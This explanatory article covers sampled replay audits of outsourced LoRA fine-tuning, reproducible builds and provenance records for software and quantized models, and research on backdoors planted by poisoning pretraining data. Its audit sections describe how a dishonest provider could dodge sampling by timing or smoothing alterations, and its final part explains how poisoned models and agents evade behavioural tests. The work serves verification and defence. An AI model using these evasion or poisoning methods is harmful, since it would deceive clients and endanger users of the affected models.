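Replaying every step of a run, as Gensyn hopes volunteers will do with Open-1B, takes at least as much computation as the training did. An auditor without that much computing power can replay a random sample of steps, as long as the trainer can't predict which ones. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) applies this idea to cases where a client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model with LoRA. Every replayed bit has to match, as with Open-1B. But ReplayAudit isn't designed to produce identical results on different chips, so the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider.

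### From the recipe to the replay

An audit has five phases:

1. The client and provider fix the recipe. They publish hashes of the dataset, the base model and the settings, along with the rule for choosing which steps to check.
2. The provider trains the model and commits to a record of each step. The record holds hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after the step, as well as the loss, the learning rate and the size of the weight update. It also contains a hash of the previous record, which fixes their order. Every few steps (five in the main experiments), the provider saves a complete checkpoint.
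3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by sending the auditor the last hash in the chain, a Merkle root of all the records and a hash of the final weights.
4. A random value published after the seal determines which steps the auditor checks.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays the steps up to and including the chosen one, and compares the results with the records.

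With a checkpoint every $g$ steps, the replay for step $i$ starts from the checkpoint at step

$$\kappa = g\left\lfloor \frac{i-1}{g} \right\rfloor$$

For step 34 and $g = 5$, this is step 30, so the auditor replays steps 31 to 34.

The seal has to come before the steps are drawn, because a server that knew the sample could run only those steps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) pointed this out in *VeriML*, an early system that gave cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen training steps. ReplayAudit's design takes its random value from drand, a network run by a voluntary consortium whose members jointly publish a new value at fixed intervals. No member can predict or steer the value alone. To choose the steps, the program combines the first value published after the seal with the last hash in the chain.

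The auditor must also accept only one seal. Otherwise, a provider with 10 invalid steps out of 200 could keep changing some harmless detail and resealing until a draw of ten steps missed all the invalid ones. This would take fewer than two attempts on average.

### Why a sealed record can still be false

The seal, like Open-1B's published hashes, only commits the provider to a record, which may have been false from the start. Replaying such a record cannot establish that the recorder was honest, as *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) says of reinforcement-learning logs.

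AFTUNE, the system presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses two separate checks. Matching hashes shows that the stored data is what the provider committed to, and recomputing a step shows whether the provider calculated it correctly. AFTUNE recomputes inside a protected area of the provider's processor, so the client never sees the model's weights. ReplayAudit instead requires the provider to show the auditor the checkpoints and batches.

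### What the checkpoint must hold

If a checkpoint held only the weights, an honest provider would fail the audit. The runs in ReplayAudit use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Suppose that a weight's gradient has been 1 for many steps and the next batch gives −1. With the usual settings, the average gradient becomes

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

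so the weight keeps moving in its earlier direction. An optimizer restarted with empty averages would use only the −1 and move the weight the opposite way.

The scheduler, which sets the learning rate, matters for a similar reason. In these runs the rate starts at 0.0002 and falls along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, a replay that began at the halfway point but restarted the schedule would at first make updates about twice as large as it should. Without the random-number state, dropout would switch off different parts of the network, and without the data position the replay would use the wrong batch.

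Some training programs need to save more. *CropCop* (2026) trains a plant-disease classifier in time-limited sessions, and its checkpoints also include a running average of the weights and the scaling factor for low-precision arithmetic. Even the data position can be more than one number, because data loaders often read ahead. When training resumes, the data-loading system *Zephon* (2026) reprocesses the unfinished chunks of data and discards the examples it has already delivered.

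Comparing the complete state also exposes tampering that leaves the weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues took copies of an honest run, altered the optimizer's running averages in one and the data position in another, and recomputed the seals. Both copies failed the replay check.

Checkpoints can be frequent because LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a complete checkpoint took up 61 MB, compared with 16 GB for Open-1B.

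### The chance of finding an invalid step

If $k$ of a run's $N$ steps are invalid and the auditor checks $s$ different steps at random, the probability of checking at least one invalid step is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

Take a run of 200 steps and an auditor who checks 10. The chance of finding a single invalid step is 10/200, or 5.00%. Five invalid steps escape only if all five are among the 190 that the auditor doesn't check, so the chance of detection is

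$$1 - \frac{190}{200}\cdot\frac{189}{199}\cdot\frac{188}{198}\cdot\frac{187}{197}\cdot\frac{186}{196} = 22.83\%$$

With ten invalid steps, the chance of checking at least one of them rises to 40.85%. To raise that chance to 90%, the auditor would have to check 180 steps if one is invalid, 74 if five are and 41 if ten are.

As with SciCheck, sampling works much better against a provider who skips a tenth of the training to save money than against a saboteur who alters a single step. In a run as long as Open-1B's, ten checks would have about a 0.01% chance of landing on the altered step.

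ReplayAudit detects tampering somewhat more often than the formula predicts, because the auditor also checks the steps replayed on the way to each chosen one. Suppose somebody alters step 51 and the provider saves a checkpoint every five steps. Drawing any step from 51 to 55 exposes the change. So does drawing step 56, because the auditor checks how much the loss changed from step 55 and replays that block as well. If the auditor draws ten steps out of 200, the chance of drawing at least one of these six is 26.8%. A saboteur who knows where the checkpoints are would instead alter step 55, the last in its block. Only draws of 55 and 56 would then expose the change, and the chance of detection would fall to 9.8%.

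### Why later steps can still pass

In that example, the checkpoint at step 55 contains the altered state. As with an altered checkpoint in Open-1B, all later steps match if the provider trains honestly from there, so the auditor could check every step from 57 to 200 without finding anything.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an altered block that escapes checking becomes the trusted starting point for its neighbours. They argue that their system is still as secure as spot checks on files in cloud storage. This comparison overstates the system's security, because damage to one block of a stored file stays in that block, while altered weights affect all the training that follows.

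### Using the training log to choose steps

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking unusual steps more often. For each step $i$, they take the change in loss since the previous step, $d_i$, and the size of the weight update, $u_i$, and compute

$$a_i = \frac{|d_i - m_d|}{b_d} + \frac{|u_i - m_u|}{b_u}$$

Here $m$ is the median over the run and $b$ measures the typical distance from it. The 15% of steps with the highest scores form a high-anomaly group, which receives 80% of the checks. In a 200-step run with ten checks, the auditor draws eight steps from this group of 30, then two from the 192 steps not yet drawn.

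The researchers tested the ranking on six real 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with five altered steps. In three runs they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, and in the other three they skipped the weight update. The high-anomaly group contained 9 of the 15 learning-rate deviations but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates, where about two would be expected by chance.

For the learning-rate deviations, the calculated chance that ten checks would include an altered step rose from 22.83% to 64.02%. For skipped updates, the chance fell to 5.15% in two runs and rose to 30.45% in the third.

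The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference. A quadrupled update can be far above the median, but a skipped update can't be smaller than zero, and honest updates also become very small as the learning rate falls. Checking for updates of size zero would catch skips that the provider reports truthfully, but honest runs can also contain skipped updates. *CropCop* recorded ten that were skipped by its mixed-precision arithmetic.

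A dishonest provider can also smooth the numbers it reports. When Xia and colleagues smoothed the figures for the altered steps, none of those steps fell in the high-anomaly group. The auditor then needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of drawing an altered step, compared with 74 for purely random selection. The ranking is therefore better suited to finding faults and undeclared changes, where nobody has falsified the log, than deliberate tampering.

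Jin and colleagues instead choose blocks based on what an attack must alter. Replacing training examples changes the input to the first layers, so an auditor worried about poisoned data can check only those layers. The 1,401 poisoned examples in one published attack would affect at least 22 blocks of four steps each. A random 10% sample of the first-layer blocks would have a 90% chance of including at least one affected block. Smoothing the log would not help the attacker.

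### Does guided selection save time?

Xia and colleagues measured audit time on 100-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using A100 GPUs. They used the known positions of the altered steps to find how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of sampling an altered step. They then timed audits of that size on a single honest run, so that no audit ended early with a rejection.

| Alteration | Altered steps in the high-anomaly group | Checks: random / guided | Median time: random / guided | Change |
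|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s | +38% |

In practice, the auditor can't choose the number of checks this way, because they don't know how many steps somebody altered or how many of those the ranking will catch.

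The verifier also repeats a lot of work, because it replays each chosen step separately. Checking all 100 steps meant replaying 395 steps, which took 766 seconds, or about 1.9 seconds per replayed step. At that speed, replaying the run once from start to finish would check every step in roughly 200 seconds, less time than the random audit of 37 steps took.

Sampling becomes worthwhile in longer runs. If a tenth of the steps in a 10,000-step run are invalid, 22 random checks give a 90% chance of finding one. Each check replays about four steps, so the auditor would replay fewer than 100 steps in total.

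### The cost of exact replay

Xia and colleagues trained models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on NVIDIA RTX 6000D GPUs, then replayed 2,100 steps with matching hardware and software. Every step matched bit for bit. These tests didn't cover an auditor with another type of GPU. In a separate test, a CPU and a GPU disagreed on up to 0.195% of the values in a BF16 matrix multiplication.

If the steps count as independent tests, 2,100 matches in a row mean, with 95% confidence, that honest steps mismatch less than about 0.14% of the time. At that upper limit, an audit that replays 34 steps would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The true rate may be far lower, but an auditor should replay a mismatched step again before accusing anyone.

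Deterministic training was 9% to 11% slower than ordinary training in the full runs with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which used texts of 512 tokens. A separate benchmark, which also included the cost of hashing and recording, found larger slowdowns, especially for longer texts:

| Text length in tokens | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.4% | 13.4% |
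| 1,024 | 37.6% | 25.9% |
| 2,048 | 78.6% | 49.9% |

Hashing and recording accounted for at most about 1.2 percentage points of this. The provider incurs the overhead of deterministic kernels at every step, even if the auditor checks only a few.

Attention is a likely reason the slowdown grows with text length, because it takes up a larger share of the work in longer texts. Qiang and colleagues found that its backward pass can lose about 38% of its throughput when made deterministic, and they note that other operations usually lose little speed. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a smaller loss, up to 25%, for FlashAttention-4, a newer set of attention kernels.

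But this can't be the whole explanation, because a 38% loss of throughput makes the backward pass of attention take only about 61% longer, while deterministic kernels made the smaller model's entire step take 77% longer at 2,048 tokens. The deterministic settings probably also replaced some other fast kernels with much slower ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 8.2% on H100s, which suggests that better kernels could remove much of the extra time. Su and colleagues don't need deterministic kernels because they allow a tolerance, but this leaves some room for tampering.

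### What was live and what was simulated

The most complete live test was an audit of a 100-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 6000D. The researchers planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After the seal, the program drew steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74.

The first seven passed. At step 35, the recorded update size was zero, but the replay produced 0.085, so the audit stopped with a rejection. By then it had replayed 34 steps, only 16 of them distinct, in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two changes, and a check of an unaltered step passed.

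The type of mismatch can help an investigator find the cause. At steps 19 and 35, the training was correct and only the reported number was wrong, which would point to altered records or a logging bug. At step 51, the training state was wrong too, so the cause could also be a chip fault or an undeclared change.

This audit used only one random draw, so it provides little evidence of how often ReplayAudit would catch such changes. All nine live audits of altered runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended in rejection, but each combination of alteration and selection method had only one draw.

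The much larger set of 630,000 audits was simulated without training any models. The simulator decided which steps would fail a check, and in some cases it treated one skipped update as making 39 or 47 steps invalid. In those cases, ten checks gave detection rates of about 90% or higher. Those rates don't apply to a provider who alters one step and then trains honestly from the result. The simulation also produced no false alarms in 15,000 clean audits, but this isn't evidence about the effects of rounding on real GPUs.

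Parts of the design also remain untested at full scale. ReplayAudit used drand only in a small test with a two-layer model. In the 7-billion-parameter audit, local software drew the steps, which is enough for an auditor who controls that software. Anyone else has to trust the auditor's word that the draw came after the seal.

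## Build records: linking a model file to the process that produced it

An auditor can replay a training step only if somebody recorded the data, software and hardware that produced it. Software developers have worked on a simpler version of this problem for more than a decade. Most people install programs that somebody else has compiled (translated from readable source code into machine code). Anyone can inspect the source code of free software, but inspecting it doesn't protect a user whose copy came from a compromised build server.

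### How Debian checks its packages

In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate its output bit for bit. Differences between machines often prevent this. The Reproducible Builds project explains in its guide *Recording the build environment* that developers can either make each detail of the environment irrelevant to the output or record it so that others can recreate it.

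Debian, a widely used version of Linux, records how each package was built in a "buildinfo" file. According to the Debian wiki, this file contains the processor type, hashes of the source and the finished packages, and the name and version of every package installed on the build machine. The builder usually signs the file, which means they claim to have carried out that build but don't vouch for the program's safety.

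A public service then takes each buildinfo file, recreates the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the copy Debian distributes. In May 2026 it could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for standard PC processors in Debian's next release, according to Levsen's figures. That month Debian's release team began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*. Developers can still ask for exceptions.

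A failed hash comparison doesn't show what changed, so the project also maintains diffoscope, which unpacks both files and any archives inside them, converts the contents into readable text where it can and displays the differences. The most common differences are build dates and directory names. Sometimes the contents are the same but in a different order, and *Nix* (2026) explains how parallel work can cause this. If one task takes 5 seconds and another takes 10, a faster processor may finish the second task first. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that some packages store the number of processor cores on the build machine.

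Differences like these are usually harmless, but an extra function in the machine code needs an explanation. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) ran diffoscope on 12,283 mismatched files and sorted the causes automatically by searching its output for patterns such as timestamps. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, warn that diffoscope cannot entirely replace an engineer's judgement.

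Python packages make up much of the software used for training, and their rebuilds match the published versions far less often than those of Debian packages. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, studied 12,180 popular releases and found that only 15.4% of rebuilds with one tool and 19.1% with another were identical to the published package. When their own program ignored differences that it classed as harmless, it could establish equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source code. An investigator who rebuilds a training library should therefore expect a mismatch even if nobody has tampered with it. The rules for ignoring differences also have to be narrow enough that they don't hide altered code.

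Records lose their value if the files they refer to disappear. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had been reproducible when they were released. About 17% no longer built, mostly because of missing dependencies. Of those that built, 94% still matched bit for bit.

### The XZ backdoor

In March 2024, developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on some Debian machines were using too much processor time. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he traced the delay to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. One of its maintainers, known only by the pseudonym Jia Tan, had added a backdoor that let an attacker with a particular key run commands on other people's machines.

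The attacker hid most of the backdoor's code in the project's public repository, in two files that were supposedly there to test the decompressor. The instructions that activated it were only in the release archive, the bundle of source files the project published for each new version. They took effect only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format used by Fedora and others) on a common type of Linux machine. Freund thought this restriction was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

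Rebuilding the package from the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because every honest rebuilder would have produced the same backdoored library with the same hash. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown a difference, but release archives often differ from repositories for good reasons. For example, maintainers add manuals and ready-made configuration scripts so that users need fewer tools to build the program.

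Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests comparing the built programs instead. The distributor builds the program once from the release archive and once from the repository. If the build is reproducible and the extra files are harmless, the two results should be identical. Malka tried this with the backdoored release on NixOS, another Linux distribution, and the libraries matched because the backdoor stayed inactive. After Malka set a variable that indicates an RPM build, the library built from the release archive was 258 KB and contained an extra function from the backdoor, while the one built from the repository was 210 KB.

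The comparison therefore has to use the program's normal build environment. It would also have failed if the attacker had put the activating instructions in the repository, because both builds would then have included them. But anyone reviewing the public code could then have seen the instructions.

### Re-deriving quantized language models

Downloaded model files have a similar problem. Many people run a quantized copy of a language model, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The common GGUF file format divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block and a small whole-number code for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. For example, a weight of 0.453 gets the code 5 and becomes 0.5 with a scale of 0.1, but gets the code 4 and becomes 0.404 with a scale of 0.101.

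The company that trained the model often signs its original weights, but somebody else usually makes the quantized copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat that conversion and get the same file. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. For each of the rest, they checked whether an outsider could obtain four things:

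- the full-precision weights;
- the version of the conversion program;
- any calibration file, which tells the program which weights matter most;
- the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

None of the 198 repositories met all four conditions, which was almost inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. Nineteen model cards (the descriptions published with models) gave the version of the conversion program, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the setting for multiply-add operations. The weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the models, so most lacked only the software information.

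To see what difference that information makes, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four Qwen models. The publisher had released the full-precision weights and calibration files and named the version of the conversion program. With only the information on the model card, they could reproduce one of the eight. The table shows what was missing for the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-0.8B and how many of its 335 tensors (separate arrays of weights) matched on an Apple M4 processor.

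| Information used | Multiply-add fused (the default on this machine) | Multiply-add not fused |
|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 140 | 260 |
| Model card and the number format of each tensor | 193 | 335 |

The number formats mattered because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision, so the label "4-bit" was only approximate. The file lists these formats, but the program's standard 4-bit setting doesn't reproduce them.

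The multiply-add setting matters because the conversion program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. A fused multiply-add rounds once instead of twice, so the calculated errors can differ slightly. When two scales have nearly equal errors, that difference can change which one the program keeps, and the stored codes may change too. Compilers for Apple's ARM processors fuse these operations by default, while a basic build for a PC processor does not.

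With both pieces of information, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on a PC and five on the Apple machine. Two of the files that failed on the Apple machine differed in only one tensor each, where blocks of zeros had different codes for the same values. The remaining file came from an older version of the program, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. None of the six configurations they tried reproduced this file, and the closest matched 170 of its 339 tensors. They had no particular reason to suspect the publisher, but an altered file could have given the same result.

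Turning off fused operations made almost no difference to quality. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which was within the margin of error. The program still did not turn them off by default in September 2026.

Calibration files are harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text with the same program version, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only 0.0055%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and its hash, not just instructions for remaking it.

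### Why a signature is not enough

A valid signature on a model file shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly those bytes, but not how the signer made the file. Someone who adds a backdoor while quantizing a model can sign the result just as easily as an honest publisher can. The original developer's signature can't be used to verify the quantized copy, because it covers only the full-precision weights.

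Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of the inputs: the hash of the original weights, the number formats, the calibration file, the build environment and other components such as the tokenizer. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Independent rebuilders would publish their results in a public log that only allows additions, so that nobody could quietly remove a report of a mismatch.

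Their measurements also show how much tampering can go undetected when the build record is incomplete. They changed randomly chosen weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model by one quantization step each. A verifier who had to allow for all five pairs of build environments used for calibration could miss about 2 million such changes. A verifier who knew which two environments to compare, but couldn't recreate the original, could miss about 200,000. If the verifier can recreate the original environment exactly, even one change alters the hash.

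An attacker who chooses the positions carefully needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small edits to the weights for a single token. None of their statistical tests detected the edits. Exact re-derivation would detect them, but it would miss a backdoor planted in the full-precision weights, because a conversion done without tampering would reproduce it.

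### What a record of a training run should contain

A training run has many more inputs than a quantization, and it can last for months while people restart jobs and update machines. A useful build record contains at least the following:

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Code commit and settings, including any uncommitted changes | To run the same program and find unauthorised edits |
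| Hashes of the container image, libraries and driver, plus compiler settings | To recreate the arithmetic |
| Hashes of the data, its order and the position at each checkpoint | To detect added, missing or rearranged examples |
| Seeds and the type of random-number generator | To repeat the random choices |
| Number of GPUs and how the job divided the model and each batch among them | To add gradients in the same order |
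| GPU models, and which machine did which work | To choose suitable hardware and trace faults |
| Hashes of complete checkpoints | To find where a replay first differs |
| Every change and restart, with the person responsible and the time | To connect a difference with an event |

The record should include the hash of the container image that holds the job's software, because somebody can replace an image without changing its name. Reproducible Builds' *Review of Debian .buildinfo file* describes a similar problem in Debian, where a package's name, version and processor type don't always identify one exact file. The laboratory also needs to keep the image itself, or it may be unable to repeat the run, just as the Android apps can no longer be built.

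*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar record, covering the data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware and run details, including hashes of the final files. It doesn't mention how the job divides work among GPUs, which can change the weights even when everything else is the same. The record stores seeds and driver versions as hashes. An investigator could identify a driver by hashing each release name until one matched, but could not find a random 64-bit seed this way, because there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possibilities. The auditor therefore needs the actual values, even if the public sees only their hashes.

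### Testing whether a driver update explains a mismatch

Suppose a laboratory's training runs normally repeat bit for bit, and it replays a sample of steps from one of them. All the replays before step 40,000 match, but none of the later ones do, even though each replay starts from the run's own saved checkpoint. An engineer with access to the job resigned that same week. The timing might suggest sabotage.

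The build record shows that the job restarted at step 40,000 on machines with a newer GPU driver. A driver can change how a kernel rounds, so the update may explain why the replay doesn't match the original run. The laboratory can test this by installing the newer driver on the replay machine, changing nothing else, and repeating the steps after 40,000.

If the sampled steps match bit for bit when rerun with the driver version from the original run, the driver explains the earlier mismatch at those steps. Altered data or weights would almost certainly have left some difference. The investigator should get the driver directly from NVIDIA, because a copy from the suspect machine could contain the alteration. Steps outside the sample could still hide tampering, but the original mismatch is no longer a reason to suspect it.

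If the steps still don't match, the update explains at most part of the difference, and a fault or tampering becomes more likely. The laboratory can then test any other changes in the record and run known-input tests on the machines.

Without the record, the investigator would have to guess. Twelve possible drivers, eight library versions and three ways of dividing the job among GPUs would give 288 combinations to try. A single setting can have a large effect. In Liu and Tsai's experiment, 142 of the 335 tensors in the Qwen file still did not match with the correct number formats, and changing one compiler setting made all of them match.

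### Standards and proposals

Several existing standards cover parts of such a record, and Liu and Tsai compared what they require:

- OpenSSF model signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, signs a list of hashes for the released files. NVIDIA uses it for the models it publishes.
- in-toto provides signed statements about the steps in a software supply chain, including what went into each step and what came out.
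- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a record of how somebody built a file. It has general fields for dependencies and build settings, which could hold a calibration file's hash or the multiply-add setting.

These standards provide a format for recording the details that an exact rebuild needs, but they don't require all of them. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend a version of SLSA's record that makes the necessary fields compulsory for quantized models. A separate draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force would record a hash of the conversion program. The hash identifies the program, but someone with a different type of computer can't use it to build an equivalent one.

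Tan and colleagues focus on how a company should use these records. They propose an automatic gate that checks every model before it enters the company's training or production systems. The gate verifies signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, the gate quarantines a downloaded model because it has no identified signer and its format can run code as it loads.

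The signed record includes the hash of the model file, so the gate would make it harder to attach one model's record to another. But the gate doesn't repeat any training, so a false claim with a valid signature could pass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors could also get through. Their paper outlines how to evaluate the gate but doesn't yet report results.

Hatta's proposal of June 2026 goes further by making rebuilding part of the definition. Four of its seven requirements apply directly to ordinary training runs. Developers would have to publish a complete, machine-readable list of inputs, make training deterministic, and either specify the software and hardware or supply libraries that remove the differences between machines. Independent organisations would then repeat the training, or at least run the finished model, and publish hashes of the results. Two others concern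 future systems that modify their own training code, and Hatta calls one of these requirements a research target that no existing design demonstrably meets.

Finally, the scheme must be affordable. Hatta suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a run. Where exact repetition isn't feasible, developers would declare a "reproducibility budget" consisting of a numerical tolerance and a statistical test. Hatta doesn't explain how to choose the tolerance, a serious gap because the right figure can vary so much between checkpoints.

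### What if the record is false?

The person who writes a build record may lie, and someone who steals the signing key can lie in that person's name. Signing the record more carefully doesn't solve this. Debian addresses the problem by having other people repeat the build, and Levsen asks for more independent rebuilders so that users don't have to trust the one he runs. For a large training run, an investigator can replay a sample of the steps for the same purpose. The investigator can also compare the record with logs that the trainer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's list of the machines it supplied.

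Independent rebuilders can still all be wrong if they use the same compromised tool. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the classic statement of this problem, describes a compiler with two hidden behaviours. It adds a backdoor when it compiles the login program, and it adds both behaviours to any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker can then delete every trace of them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler will produce another compromised copy.

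Malka's method for checking XZ has the same weakness, since it assumes that the suspect copy of XZ hasn't corrupted the build it is later compared with. Malka calls Thompson's attack completely undetectable, but David A. Wheeler had already published a way to detect it, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that $c$ is a suspect compiler that its developers built with itself, $s$ is its published source code and $T$ is an unrelated compiler. Writing $T(s)$ for the program that $T$ produces from $s$, the investigator computes

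$$c_1 = T(s), \qquad c_2 = c_1(s)$$

and checks whether $c_2$ is bit-identical to $c$. The machine code of $c_1$ will normally differ from that of $c$, because different compilers produced them. But if $c$ is honest, both follow the same source code, so they should produce identical output when they compile $s$. If $c$ contains Thompson's backdoor and $T$ does not, $c_2$ will be clean and the comparison will fail.

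The method requires deterministic compilation. $T$ can contain errors or even other backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read that source to check it is harmless.

An investigator could use the same idea to check a training library by compiling its source code with two unrelated compilers and running the same training step with both versions. The machine code would differ, but the resulting weights should be identical if the source and settings fix the order and rounding of every operation. A mismatch would show that at least one compiler had changed the calculation, perhaps innocently, such as by fusing a multiplication with an addition.

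This is difficult on NVIDIA's GPUs because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for important parts of its compiler and driver. The closest substitute is to repeat the step on another manufacturer's processor, using that manufacturer's tools, as auditors of Open-1B can already do.

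## Poisoned models that pass behavioural tests

Many customers have no build record, no checkpoints and no way to replay a training step, so they can only test the finished model. Such tests can show that a model is worse than it should be, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger appears.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means slipping harmful documents into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

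Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The poisoned models wrote coherently except after the trigger, when the perplexity of their output rose by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text.

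The pattern also held for fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

A backdoor can leave the rest of a model's behaviour almost unchanged. During training, the model lowers its loss on the poisoned documents by learning what follows the trigger. The trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so learning this need not affect the model's predictions for other text.

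Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. On eight standard benchmarks, its scores differed from those of the unpoisoned model by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. On the benchmark with the largest difference, remeasuring the unpoisoned model gave a result 1.5 points away from its published score.

Benchmark scores can even make an unpoisoned model look more suspicious than a poisoned one. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned to make it obey harmful requests containing a trigger. The model obeyed such requests 96% of the time and refused every harmful test request that contained neither the trigger nor a similar phrase. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned without any poison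 50%. An investigator looking for damage would therefore have suspected the unpoisoned fine-tuned model first.

The loss on held-out text is unlikely to reveal so little poison either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with larger shares of poison and no backdoor. Perplexity on clean text rose by a fraction $\Delta$ that followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

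$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poisoning 1% of the data raises perplexity by 1% and that $a = 1/2$. Poisoning 0.00016% would then raise perplexity by about 0.013%, which is 0.00013 nats of loss. The typical spread between seeds in Chang and colleagues' runs was about 100 times as large.

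### Does the backdoor survive post-training?

The 250-document result is limited because Souly and colleagues measured most of their pretraining backdoors before any post-training. When they fine-tuned the language-switching model on examples of correct behaviour, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that producing gibberish is a simple target behaviour, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data.

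*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up study from October 2026 by Hu, Hu and colleagues, supports this caution. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoned text trained the agents to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any attempt produced the malicious command.

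With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agents succeeded on average 92.7% of the time when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and 10.5% of the time when it was a rare string of characters. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. None of the finished agents produced the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary command requests.

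But 0.1% of the text is hundreds of thousands of documents. The next table gives success rates for the rare string with fewer documents, measured after all post-training.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents had no measurable effect at any of the three model sizes. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behaviour and measured it earlier in training, but it means 250 documents is not a general figure for how much poison a finished model can tolerate.

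Each result in the table comes from a single run, and chance seems to affect the results strongly. With 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger, 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with three different seeds had success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. Repeating a poisoned training run with a new seed may therefore produce a much weaker or stronger backdoor.

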